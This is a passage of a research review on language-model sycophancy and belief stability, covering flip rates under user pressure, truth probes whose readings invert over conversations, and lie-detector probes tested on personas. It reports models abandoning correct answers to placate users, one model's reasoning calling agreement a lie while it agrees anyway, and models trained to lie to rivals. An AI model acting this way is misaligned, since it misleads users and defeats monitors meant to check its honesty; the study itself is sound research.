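These percentages can only rise, because each conversation stops at its first collapse, so the rise doesn't show that pressure builds up. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 25 of the 100 false claims in the first five turns and 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five, but only 8 of 55, 5 of 47 and 7 of 42 in the three five-turn blocks after that. If each challenge pushed the model closer to a threshold, the risk of collapse should have risen. It fell after the tenth turn, but that may be because the conversations that were easiest to overturn ended first, so the figures don't rule out a build-up.

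Falls in the firmness score did not reliably predict a later collapse. In a conversation about whether traffic lights weigh cars, DeepSeek V4 Pro still had the top score at turn 9 and collapsed at turn 12. This looks more like a sudden flip than gradual drift, although a five-point scale could miss small declines.

DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted 50 per cent of the false claims within five turns under adaptive pressure from a simulated user and 20 per cent under fixed messages. Fixed messages are still better for testing multistability, because an adaptive user responds to the model, so the outcome reflects the user's behaviour as well as the model's.

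### What a flip rate hides

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue that a flip rate means little without the details of the experiment. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer already in the conversation, and one line of pressure from the user, followed by a request to answer again. A matched control omitted only the line of pressure. They measured the effect of the pressure as the flip rate with the line minus the flip rate without it. On longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to about a quarter of its answers even in the control, and a flip rate without this subtraction would have counted those changes as sycophancy.

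Most of the questions asked whether the narrator of a short moral scenario had done something wrong or acceptable. Some challenges stated the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, while others disputed the answer without giving a verdict. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 percentage points, but a mild dispute raised it by 5. The same two challenges raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate by 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the ranking was similar from one opinion to another (average correlation 0.82) and from one dispute to another (0.88), but the opinion rankings and dispute rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). A benchmark that uses only one kind of challenge therefore can't identify the most sycophantic model in general.

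The effect also depends on how close the model already was to changing its answer. Huang and Zhang first asked each model about every scenario 21 times. The effect of the fairly confident opinion was about 40 points larger in scenarios where at least 4 of the 21 answers had disagreed with the rest than in those where all 21 had been the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten scenarios where its answers had been most divided, 17.5 points where they had all been the same, and 25.5 points overall. The opinion did not sway Claude Opus 5 even where its answers had been divided.

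In a further test, the researchers put the model's less usual answer into the conversation and then applied pressure. Nine of the ten models returned to their usual answer 32 to 77 points more often than in the control, almost regardless of what the user said. This would be expected if a model had a single preferred answer to each question and any disturbance could send it back to that answer. But without pressure, models kept the planted answer more often than they would have chosen it when answering afresh, so having an answer in the conversation does make a model somewhat more likely to keep it.

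The format of the reply can also distort the result. Under pressure, models shifted toward the word "no", by as much as 26 points. A "no" means that the action was acceptable if the question is "Was the action wrong?", but unacceptable if the question is "Was the action acceptable?" If an experiment uses only one of these questions, a preference for the word "no" may therefore look like a change of verdict.

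In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in the SycEval benchmark. In SycEval's results, models gave way more often when the user objected before the model answered than after. But at the two mildest levels of pressure, only the early objection named an alternative answer. Gupta and colleagues added a later objection that also named one, and tested three small open models in five set-ups. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, models in three of the five set-ups gave way more often to the later objection.

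Formatting instructions also affected how often models reversed their answers. When the request to answer with a single letter was in the question instead of the objection, the flip rate rose by 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5 3B and fell by 8 for Qwen3 4B on the same 36 questions. The request was worded slightly differently in the two positions, but both models received the same two versions.

### Rewording the question

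A user may also reword a question without changing its meaning, and a model with a settled belief should give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that formatting changes that preserve a prompt's meaning can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

He and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku to "Think again" about a maths problem in each of five follow-up turns, giving a new paraphrase of the problem each time. Accuracy fell from 82 to 73 per cent. When they used "You are wrong" instead, again with paraphrases, it fell from 80 to 50 per cent, so the challenge seems to have had more effect than the paraphrase. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, challenges lowered long-run accuracy by 12 points on their own but by only 4 with a paraphrase, perhaps because the paraphrase directed the model back to the problem. All of these conditions included a challenge, so they can't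 show the effect of rewording alone.

### Confidence before and after a challenge

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how a model's confidence changes when it is shown its own answer and then contradicted. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence from the scores of the two options, adjusted so that confidence matched accuracy. The model then received advice, supposedly from a second model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. In some conversations the first answer was visible, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

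In this design, the researchers could measure the model's initial confidence and then erase its answer from the context, which is impossible with human subjects.

The model changed 13.1 per cent of its first answers when it could see them and 32.5 per cent when they were hidden. Seeing its answer also made it more confident. When the advice contained no recommendation, a visible answer raised its confidence to about 21 percentage points above what the evidence justified. The model wasn't only copying the displayed answer, because in an easier task it changed a wrong answer that the researchers displayed as its own 74.5 per cent of the time.

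*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six recent open models, which assigned up to 26 per cent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. This fits the finding that an argument is more likely to persuade a model when a note credits the argument to that model.

Disagreement had the opposite effect, and it was also too strong. By Bayes' rule, if the model's confidence in its answer is c and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, the new odds that the answer is right are

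c/(1 − c) × (1 − a)/a

These odds are even when c = a. An ideal reasoner should therefore switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, so their advice should never change the answer.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched answers more than half the time unless its confidence exceeded a certain threshold. The threshold was 0.77 for an adviser with 50 per cent accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60 per cent, and 0.96 for one with 70 per cent. Gemma therefore gave advice no better than chance as much weight as an ideal reasoner would give an adviser with 77 per cent accuracy. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

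The model nearly always switched its answer when its confidence was below these levels, and abruptly stopped switching above them. This would make a model appear stubborn on one question and pliable on the next, but a single threshold is enough to explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues found one switching point for each level of the adviser's accuracy. Evidence for two stable states would be a switching point that also depended on which answer the model had held before.

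### Why models give way

These reversals have three main explanations. The model may have been unsure of its first answer. It may infer from the objection that it has probably made a mistake. Or its training may have taught it to defer to users, regardless of what it treats as true.

A model can rationally reverse its answer if it treats the user's objection as evidence of a mistake. Suppose that users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by three. Confidence of 60 per cent falls to 33 per cent, so the answer should change, but confidence of 99 per cent falls only to 97 per cent. If this explains the reversals, objections should overturn low-confidence answers and rarely affect high-confidence ones. We would expect the same pattern if low initial confidence caused the reversals, whereas learned deference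 could overturn both kinds of answer.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures how firmly a model holds its answer separately from how much a user's suggestion influences it. The model's lead is the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, if only the two answers are possible, a push of 2 changes a lead of 1 to −1, so the probability of the model's original answer falls from 73 to 27 per cent and the model switches. The same push reduces a lead of 4 to 2, so the probability falls from 98 to 88 per cent and the model keeps its answer.

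Yao and colleagues studied 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. Post-training made the lead of a model's preferred answer two to twenty times as large. When the user's suggestion came in the same message as the question, its effect varied much less than this lead, so firm answers rarely flipped. How often an answer changes in response to such suggestions therefore depends largely on the model's initial confidence. Suggestions also influenced models with only pretraining, and an expert's claim affected them more than an unreliable stranger's.

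When the user replied "I think the answer is X", post-trained models changed their answers to 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came with the question. Several models changed nearly all of their firmest answers. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct was an exception, changing only about a quarter.

Neither low initial confidence nor a reasonable inference from one user's opinion can explain why the firmest answers flipped. This behaviour, which Yao and colleagues call compliance, is also hard to reconcile with Kumaran's finding that models are less likely to change an answer that is visible to them. The results may differ because the opposing advice in Kumaran's study came from another model, so rejecting it did not mean contradicting the user.

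Comparing training stages gives further evidence that models learn to defer. When the user only said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models with only pretraining mostly kept their answers and almost never gave up their firmest ones. Every post-trained version gave up answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. This effect was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example replies. The next stage, which rewards preferred replies, reduced the effect in one family of models and increased it in another. So rewarding agreeable replies may not be the original cause.

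Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 versions of models from 30 training histories. They put a verdict on a moral scenario into the conversation and compared how often the model reversed it after pressure from the user and after a neutral remark. In most of the histories, pressure already raised this flip rate before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion raised it by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points soon after the developers added texts containing instructions to the training data. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, the effect was present in the earliest version tested. In Apertus 8B, it stayed small until post-training.

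The disagreement may come partly from differences in the kind of pressure applied. The pretrained models Yao tested resisted bare objections better than named alternatives, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up about half its answers to a named alternative even before post-training. Yao also tested answers the models had chosen themselves, while Huang and Cai planted both verdicts, so half the planted verdicts contradicted whatever view the model already had. Modern pretraining data may also contain enough dialogue to teach models deference before post-training begins.

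Post-training appears to determine which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions from the behaviour of other versions of the model, after allowing for what those versions did without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, predicting from an earlier stage of its own post-training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. Predicting from a model with the same pretraining but different post-training removed only 19 per cent. If reversals depended only on question difficulty, the two models that shared pretraining should have given way on more of the same questions.

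Some models appear to treat an objection as a reason to check. When Huang and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on arithmetic problems, it wrote out a new calculation in 15 per cent of its replies without pressure and in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the civil objections. About nine in ten of the recalculations under these objections reached the right answer. Under pressure, the model abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually showed no new working, and under an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A model that corrects itself and one that gives in could therefore have the same flip rate.

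Some models write out their reasoning before replying. Tang and colleagues examined this reasoning in four models at the point where they abandoned the correct position, and found that it still contained that position in 50 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. In cases like this, the belief that guided the reasoning probably stayed the same even though the stated answer flipped.

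None of the three explanations covers all of this. A model's confidence in an answer largely determines how easily a suggestion in the prompt can change it, and some models do recheck their answer after an objection. Learned deference best explains why models abandon firmly held answers in conversation.

### Whether related answers change too

If a reversal moved a model from one stable group of beliefs to another, its answers to related questions should change too. None of these experiments tests this, because they repeat the same question or score the same claim. The closest evidence comes from conversations about stereotypes, in which some models recommended acting on a stereotype without asserting that it was true. A model's advice can therefore move toward the user's view while its stated position stays the same.

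After a model reverses an answer, an experimenter could test whether related answers have changed too. Suppose a model says that whales are mammals, and after an objection says that they are fish. The experimenter makes several copies of the conversation and asks one new question in each, so that the new answers can't influence one another. The questions could include whether whales have gills, which depends on the changed answer; whether whales live in the sea, which is about the same animal but doesn't depend on that answer; and whether Lima is in Peru, which is unrelated.

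The best comparison would be with conversations in which the model kept its answer after the same objection. For a question near the model's threshold, sampling alone determines whether the same script reverses the answer, so the two groups of conversations differ only in the model's reply. If the log-odds that whales have gills were −4 where the model kept its answer and +1 where it reversed it, while the other two answers stayed the same, the reversal would have spread to an answer related in meaning. If they were −4 in both groups, the model would have changed only the answer the user challenged.

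If a user insists that whales are fish and the model then also says that whales have gills, the model may only be deferring to the user by saying what follows from their view. An experimenter could check this by giving the model a practical task for someone else, such as choosing equipment to monitor a stranded whale's breathing. The experimenter could also challenge the answer about gills first and then ask whether whales are fish, since two beliefs support each other only if changing either one affects the other.

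## What changes inside the model when a belief flips

When a model under pressure changes its answer to claim that whales are fish, its activations may still represent the claim as false, or they may have changed along with the answer. Researchers study this with probes trained to detect true statements.

### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with simple statements that nobody disputes, such as that Surat is in India, and matching false ones. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the statement's last token. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, x. A common kind of probe, logistic regression, then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for which the score

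s = w · x + b

tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The score is the probe's estimate of the log-odds that a statement is true. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along it a statement lies.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, review early work on directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. Collin Burns and colleagues found such directions without labels for which statements were true. They trained a probe on pairs of opposite statements, requiring only that its two probabilities add up to 1 and that one of them be close to 0. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark subtracted the average activations for false statements from the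 average for true ones. When they shifted a model's activations along the resulting direction, the model became more likely to call a false statement true.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon showed that two of the early probes failed on negated statements. Others pointed out that a probe might detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as how many people believe a statement or whether a person in the text would believe it.

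Schouten and colleagues tested whether these probes respond properly to context in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. For example, after reading that four children are playing in water, a model should assign a higher probability to the claim that the children are wet. The probes generally responded to related sentences, but unrelated sentences and strings of random characters often changed their readings too. Shifting the activations for the first sentence along the truth direction also changed the reading for the second, which suggests that the direction plays some part in how a model infers one claim from another.

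A high score therefore means that a statement's activations resemble those of the true statements in the training set. The resemblance may be due to truth or to something else those statements had in common.

### Conversations that invert the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a probe's readings from turn to turn, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions about basic science and about the model's identity, with "yes" correct for half of them. They supplied both answers to every question and recorded the activations as the model processed the word "Yes" or "No", so they could measure how the model represented even answers it would not have chosen.

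They summarised the readings as a margin, added up over all the questions in a set:

margin = Σ [s(factual answer) − s(non-factual answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the non-factual answer scores −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the reading is inverted. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, which is useful because the conversation about consciousness lowered the scores of both factual and non-factual answers.

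A warm-up experiment showed how such a probe can mislead. Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer, and they added two examples. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 11.8 per cent, and the probe's reading also inverted. The probe had most likely learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling every example by the real facts, and used it in the experiments that followed.

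They then inserted two conversations into Gemma's context as if Gemma had produced them. In one, from earlier research, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian traditions, and ends up describing itself as a god. The table shows the percentage of questions that Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
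|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | 0 |

The probe's readings changed in much the same way. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. After the first conversation, for example, the activations for "Yes, I have conscious experiences" resembled those of a factual answer more than the activations for "No" did. The inversion appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could reliably identify facts. It also appeared when the researchers held a similar live conversation with Gemma, and when they found the direction using Burns and colleagues' method.

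The readings could also change back. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin moved substantially toward the correct answers but did not become positive.

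Stories had much less effect than conversations. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed Gemma's margin. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more.

The inversion was slightly weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered questions about consciousness no better than chance even before a conversation, so the researchers could not test it further.

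Lampinen and colleagues also found a direction that predicted "yes" in the activations just before the model answers, and added it as a steering vector. In an empty context it made "yes" more likely, as intended, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. On questions about consciousness, its effect was similar before and after the conversation.

The threshold formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to many-shot prompts assumes that a steering vector changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, but here the change had the opposite sign. The steering experiment used a different direction from the probe's, so it does not show that the inverted reading caused the wrong answers.

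### How far a direction has to turn

An inverted margin can come from a small change or a large one. Let x₊ and x₋ be the activations for the factual and non-factual answers to one question. The constant b cancels when we subtract their scores, which leaves

w · (x₊ − x₋) = |w| · |x₊ − x₋| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the line from the non-factual answer to the factual one. The cosine is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. A turn from 80 to 100 degrees changes it from 0.17 to −0.17, while a turn from 30 to 150 degrees changes it from 0.87 to −0.87. Both invert the reading, so the sign alone can't reveal a jump between two states. On opposite day, the separation between the answers shrank after the first exchange and reversed over the next two, as one would expect if evidence were accumulating.

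Ordinary documents can also turn the direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters to argue for or against a statement, with or without a relevant document. For each condition, they took the difference between the activations before a true completion and those before a false one. They measured the angle between the differences with and without the document. These differences were almost at right angles in the early layers, and the angle was much smaller in the middle layers. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than documents that agreed with it, and in three of the models the angle grew again in the later layers. The inversion in Gemma may therefore be an extreme case of something that happens whenever context conflicts with a model's training.

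Describing a belief as a straight direction may also be too simple. *The Shape of Beliefs* trained separate probes for different average values in a series of random numbers. A probe that distinguished averages of 300 and 350 worked less well the further the average was from those values, because the activations lay along a curve. When the researchers steered Llama 3.2 1B in a straight line from 300 toward 700, its predictions at the halfway point had the right average but too wide a spread. Steering along the curve largely avoided this.

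### A changed belief or a changed role

Gemma's activations changed during these conversations, but what the change means is less clear. The model may have come to treat the claims about chakras as true, or it may have adopted a role, with activations that reflect what that character would treat as true. Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation, citing the swings during the argument, the similar results from live and replayed conversations, and the weaker effect of stories.

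The argument is the best of these reasons. Late in the script, the context contains both sides' points whichever copy speaks next, so the evidence about consciousness barely changes from one message to the next. A belief based on that evidence should barely change either, but the role changes with every message. The other two reasons are weaker. A reader can form a belief from a text someone else wrote, and a reader who knows a story is fiction has no reason to believe it.

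Another possibility is that the improved probe learned to detect what the speaker believes rather than what is true. The two matched in all the training examples, including the opposite-day ones, where the speaker knows the right answer but says the wrong one. In the chakra conversation, the speaker appears to believe the false claims. A belief probe would therefore pass the opposite-day test but invert here, even if the truth remained readable elsewhere in the activations.

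*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can give almost completely inverted results when its training data doesn't separate the truth from the expected answer. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish them. On conversations with rivals, that probe scored 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete inversion. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

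The information was therefore still present when the reading inverted. In most of these tests the prompt included the bit, so the second probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. The model may not have used the information. When Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also create the appearance of change. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu varied the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Probes retrained for each of 14 versions scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single probe, trained once and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Lampinen and colleagues kept their probe fixed throughout a conversation, so their result doesn't have this weakness.

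A probe that keeps tracking the truth while a model plays a role could separate the two readings. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed the persona's false answer and the ordinary assistant's true answer after the same persona instruction, so a probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. In Llama 3.3 70B, three earlier probes scored below chance on this test, although one of them had scored 0.901 when each answer followed the instruction that had produced it.

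Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions where an instruction demanded the wrong answer, such as being told to say "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. This probe scored 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.900 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 in Gemma 4 31B. It did worst on fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 in Gemma 3 for the persona of a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For most personas, though, the model's activations still clearly distinguished what was true from what the character would say.

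Gemma 3 27B is also the model whose readings inverted in the conversations about consciousness and chakras, and both teams trained their probes partly on instructed falsehoods. A long conversation may change the model more deeply than a one-line persona does. But the two teams also used different training statements and read the activations at different points. Von Klinski and colleagues read them at the marker that ends a reply, and Lampinen and colleagues at the word "Yes" or "No". An obvious next step would be to apply the newer probe to the chakra conversation, since von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges.

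A belief should affect more than the sentence that states it, so behaviour offers another test. Sturgeon and colleagues asked questions whose answers depended on a false claim that the model had apparently just made. Llama 3.3 70B reasoned from the claim 34.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training on a historical role, 70 per cent after more intensive character training, and 82 per cent when it had emergent misalignment. After ordinary role training, the model often withdrew a claim when challenged but stayed in character, so it could keep playing the role without holding the belief.

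Probe scores partly predicted whether these role-trained models would defend a claim. The models had about a 7 per cent chance of defending a claim that scored one standard deviation below average, compared with 27 per cent for a claim that scored one standard deviation above.

A third method is to look for signs of doubt in the model's activations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into the words they would tend to produce. They put a false fact in the prompt of Qwen3 8B and had the model process replies that treated it as true. The lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong" far more strongly than when the prompt contained no such fact.

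Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of invented facts, each document preceded by the fact it described. When they gave this version a new false fact in the same format, the signs of doubt almost vanished. But it still abandoned the fact more readily when challenged than models trained on that fact alone, so a lack of internal doubt doesn't guarantee that a belief is firm.

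These methods would be more informative together. If Gemma was only playing a role in the chakra conversation, words of doubt should surface while it endorses the claims, and it should rely on ordinary medicine when given a practical task for someone else. If its belief had changed, the doubt should be absent and the practical advice should follow the new view.

Either kind of change could be a stable state. The argument script gives little sign of one, since a single message from the other side reversed the reading. The incomplete recovery after the chakra conversation isn't clear evidence of hysteresis either, because the original conversation was still in the context, and a model that just added up the evidence would also have moved only part of the way back.

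### Changing what counts as true

Whether a probe classifies a statement as true depends on where its boundary between true and untrue lies. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much that boundary moves when the definition of truth changes, using sixteen open models and statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, they included two kinds that are neither. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used made-up names that no model would have seen, such as the claim that Norminsk is in Jamoates.

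The researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one of the other groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted the genuinely true statements it had accepted before and now rejected, which they call retractions. For the behavioural version, they put 100 statements from the relabelled group in the prompt and asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The table shows retractions as a percentage of the true statements tested.

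| Subject | Probe, made-up names | Probe, fiction | Answers, made-up names | Answers, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Drugs | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Word meanings | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

Statements with made-up names caused the most retractions in every row. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. In their account, models represent well-known fiction separately from fact, but represent claims about unknown names close to factual claims.

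The highest figures understate the effect, because a model can retract only what it first accepted. The models initially accepted about 61 per cent of the true statements about cities, so retracting 36.3 per cent of all those statements means retracting 59 per cent of the ones they had accepted. By the same calculation, the probe's 32.7 per cent for word meanings becomes 47 per cent.

The two halves of the experiment measure different things. The probe version changes only the classifier's labels, while the statements and the model's activations stay the same. The 32.7 per cent therefore reflects how closely true definitions resemble made-up ones in the activations, not the share of beliefs that flipped.

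The behavioural version does change the model's context, but the baseline prompt contained no extra statements. Some of the retractions may come from reading 100 statements of any kind. A model that has read about dozens of non-existent cities might also reasonably infer that the next one may be invented. A prompt with 100 ordinary true statements would have been a useful control. The experiment did not remove the statements or add contrary ones afterwards, so it can't show whether the retractions would have lasted.

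### Convergence within a single pass

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) describes another kind of stability, in which different prompts on the same subject come to produce similar activations as they pass through a model's layers. The paper studies this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom share few words, but by layer 24 their activations are close together and separate from those for questions about *Star Wars* or Narnia. Prompts about programming languages cluster at layer 19, and those about works of literature at layer 18. Chytas and Singh call the location of each cluster an attractor and estimate it by averaging the activations of many prompts on the subject.

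Chytas and Singh explain the effect with contractive maps, operations that bring any two points closer together. Take the rule "halve the number and add 3". Starting from 0, it gives 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Starting from 20, it gives 13, 9.5 and 7.75. The gap between the two sequences has shrunk from 20 to 2.5, and both are approaching 6. Chytas and Singh suggest that a model's layers act on each subject roughly like one such rule applied several times. The clusters alone don't prove this, since any model that works out what a prompt is about would probably represent prompts on the same subject in similar ways.

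Even if the explanation is right, it describes nearly the opposite of multistability. A contractive map shrinks the differences between states, so it always has exactly one resting point. The group of beliefs in the equation m = tanh(k·m + h) is contractive only when k is below 1, and its two stable states require small differences to grow. Chytas and Singh's model has several attractors only because each subject has its own map, and the prompt determines which map applies.

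The convergence also happens while the model computes a single token, before it has added anything to its context. It concerns a text's topic, so an enthusiast's and a sceptic's questions about chakras might well end up in the same region. For a belief to be stable over a conversation, the model would have to stay on one side of such a question from reply to reply, even though the same outside evidence could equally have left it on the other.

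*The Shape of Beliefs* also calls two states "attractors". When the average of the numbers in the context switched from 300 to 700, the activations of Llama 3.2 1B moved from one region to another. But each region corresponded to the numbers the model was currently processing. A multistable model could have stayed in the region for 300 for a while after the switch, and two copies given different earlier numbers could have settled in different regions while processing the same new ones.

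## How a model's earlier replies keep it in one state

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so anything that keeps it on one side of a question has to be in its context, which includes its own earlier replies.

Suppose a user asks about a herbal remedy, and the model is equally likely to reply enthusiastically or sceptically. By chance, it replies enthusiastically. When the user asks another question, the model has to continue a text in which the assistant has already praised the remedy. In the text that models learn from, people who have praised something usually go on praising it, so the first reply is evidence that the assistant favours the remedy. This makes another enthusiastic reply more likely, and once the model has written it, that reply adds to the evidence.

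There is some evidence that this loop exists. Editing the stored results for Qwen's own replies weakened its Aura persona, and models place too much confidence in answers they recognise as their own. Whether the loop can create two stable states depends on its strength.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Let s be the share of earlier replies that were enthusiastic. The table shows three invented rules for the probability that the next reply is enthusiastic.

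| Feedback | Probability for the next reply | Probability when s = 0.8 | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped | 0.25 + 0.5s | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Copied | s | 0.80 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Amplified | s² / (s² + (1 − s)²) | 0.94 | 0 or 1 |

In the equation m = tanh(k·m + h), feedback is damped when k is below 1, so an early run of enthusiastic replies fades and every conversation ends up evenly mixed. When k is above 1, feedback is amplified and a majority of either kind grows until it makes up nearly all the replies, so the conversations form two clusters.

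Copied feedback lies on the boundary between the two. It behaves like Pólya's urn, in which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the context starts with one reply of each kind, the long-run share of either kind is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Early chance events therefore have a permanent effect, but conversations spread evenly across that range instead of forming clusters.

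Under all three rules, an enthusiastic reply makes the next one more likely to be enthusiastic, so finding that a model tends to repeat itself isn't enough to tell which rule it follows.

### A model that rereads its own answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the loop without a user. They told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, writing one letter per line, while the earlier answers stayed in the context. Because there were only a few possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of each one at every step.

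They wanted to know whether the model's probabilities had the martingale property. Suppose the model currently gives option A a probability of 60 per cent. If it went on to write many different series of answers, its probability for A would rise in some and fall in others. The martingale property holds if the average over all these series stays at 60 per cent. Copied feedback has this property. Damped feedback would pull the average down toward 50 per cent, and amplified feedback would at first push it up.

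In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers give the model information about how certain it is, because they mostly repeat one option when the model strongly favours it and vary when several are plausible. A short list of answers provides little of this information, but a longer one provides enough to keep the probabilities steady.

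The early drift made Llama less accurate. On a test of common sense, it was right 78 per cent of the time when asked directly, but only 50 per cent when the researchers took its answer from a long series. When they started the series with one answer that the model had given when asked directly, accuracy rose to 74 per cent, and with five it rose to 78. So a few of its own earlier answers were enough to keep the model near its usual view.

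Part of the drift may come from the instructions. To show the layout, the prompt included a sample series of mixed letters, which a model could take as a request for variety. The researchers report that the sample affected only the format, but a 28-point fall in accuracy leaves some doubt.

Once the series has settled, a steady average also doesn't show which of the three kinds of feedback is present. The average would be steady if every run had reached the same mixture, if the runs had spread out, or if half had locked onto A and half onto B. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. To look for two stable states, one would need the distribution of final probabilities across separate runs of the same question.

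### Carryover from one question to the next

Ordinary conversations move on to new questions, so a lasting state would have to carry over from one question to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this carryover in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They looked for wrong answers in two datasets of factual questions, refusals in two datasets of mostly harmful requests, and sycophancy in two datasets where a user either hesitantly proposes a right answer or confidently proposes a wrong one. For each model and dataset, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, placing similar questions next to each other.

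They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here there are two states, such as refusing and complying. The researchers counted how often the model stayed in each state and added the two probabilities:

trace = P(refuse, given that it just refused) + P(comply, given that it just complied)

If earlier replies made no difference, the trace would be 1. A model that refused 70 per cent of requests at random would have staying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. If the model never changed state, the trace would be 2. The trace averaged 1.31 across the six datasets and was highest in the two refusal datasets, at 1.57 and 1.59.

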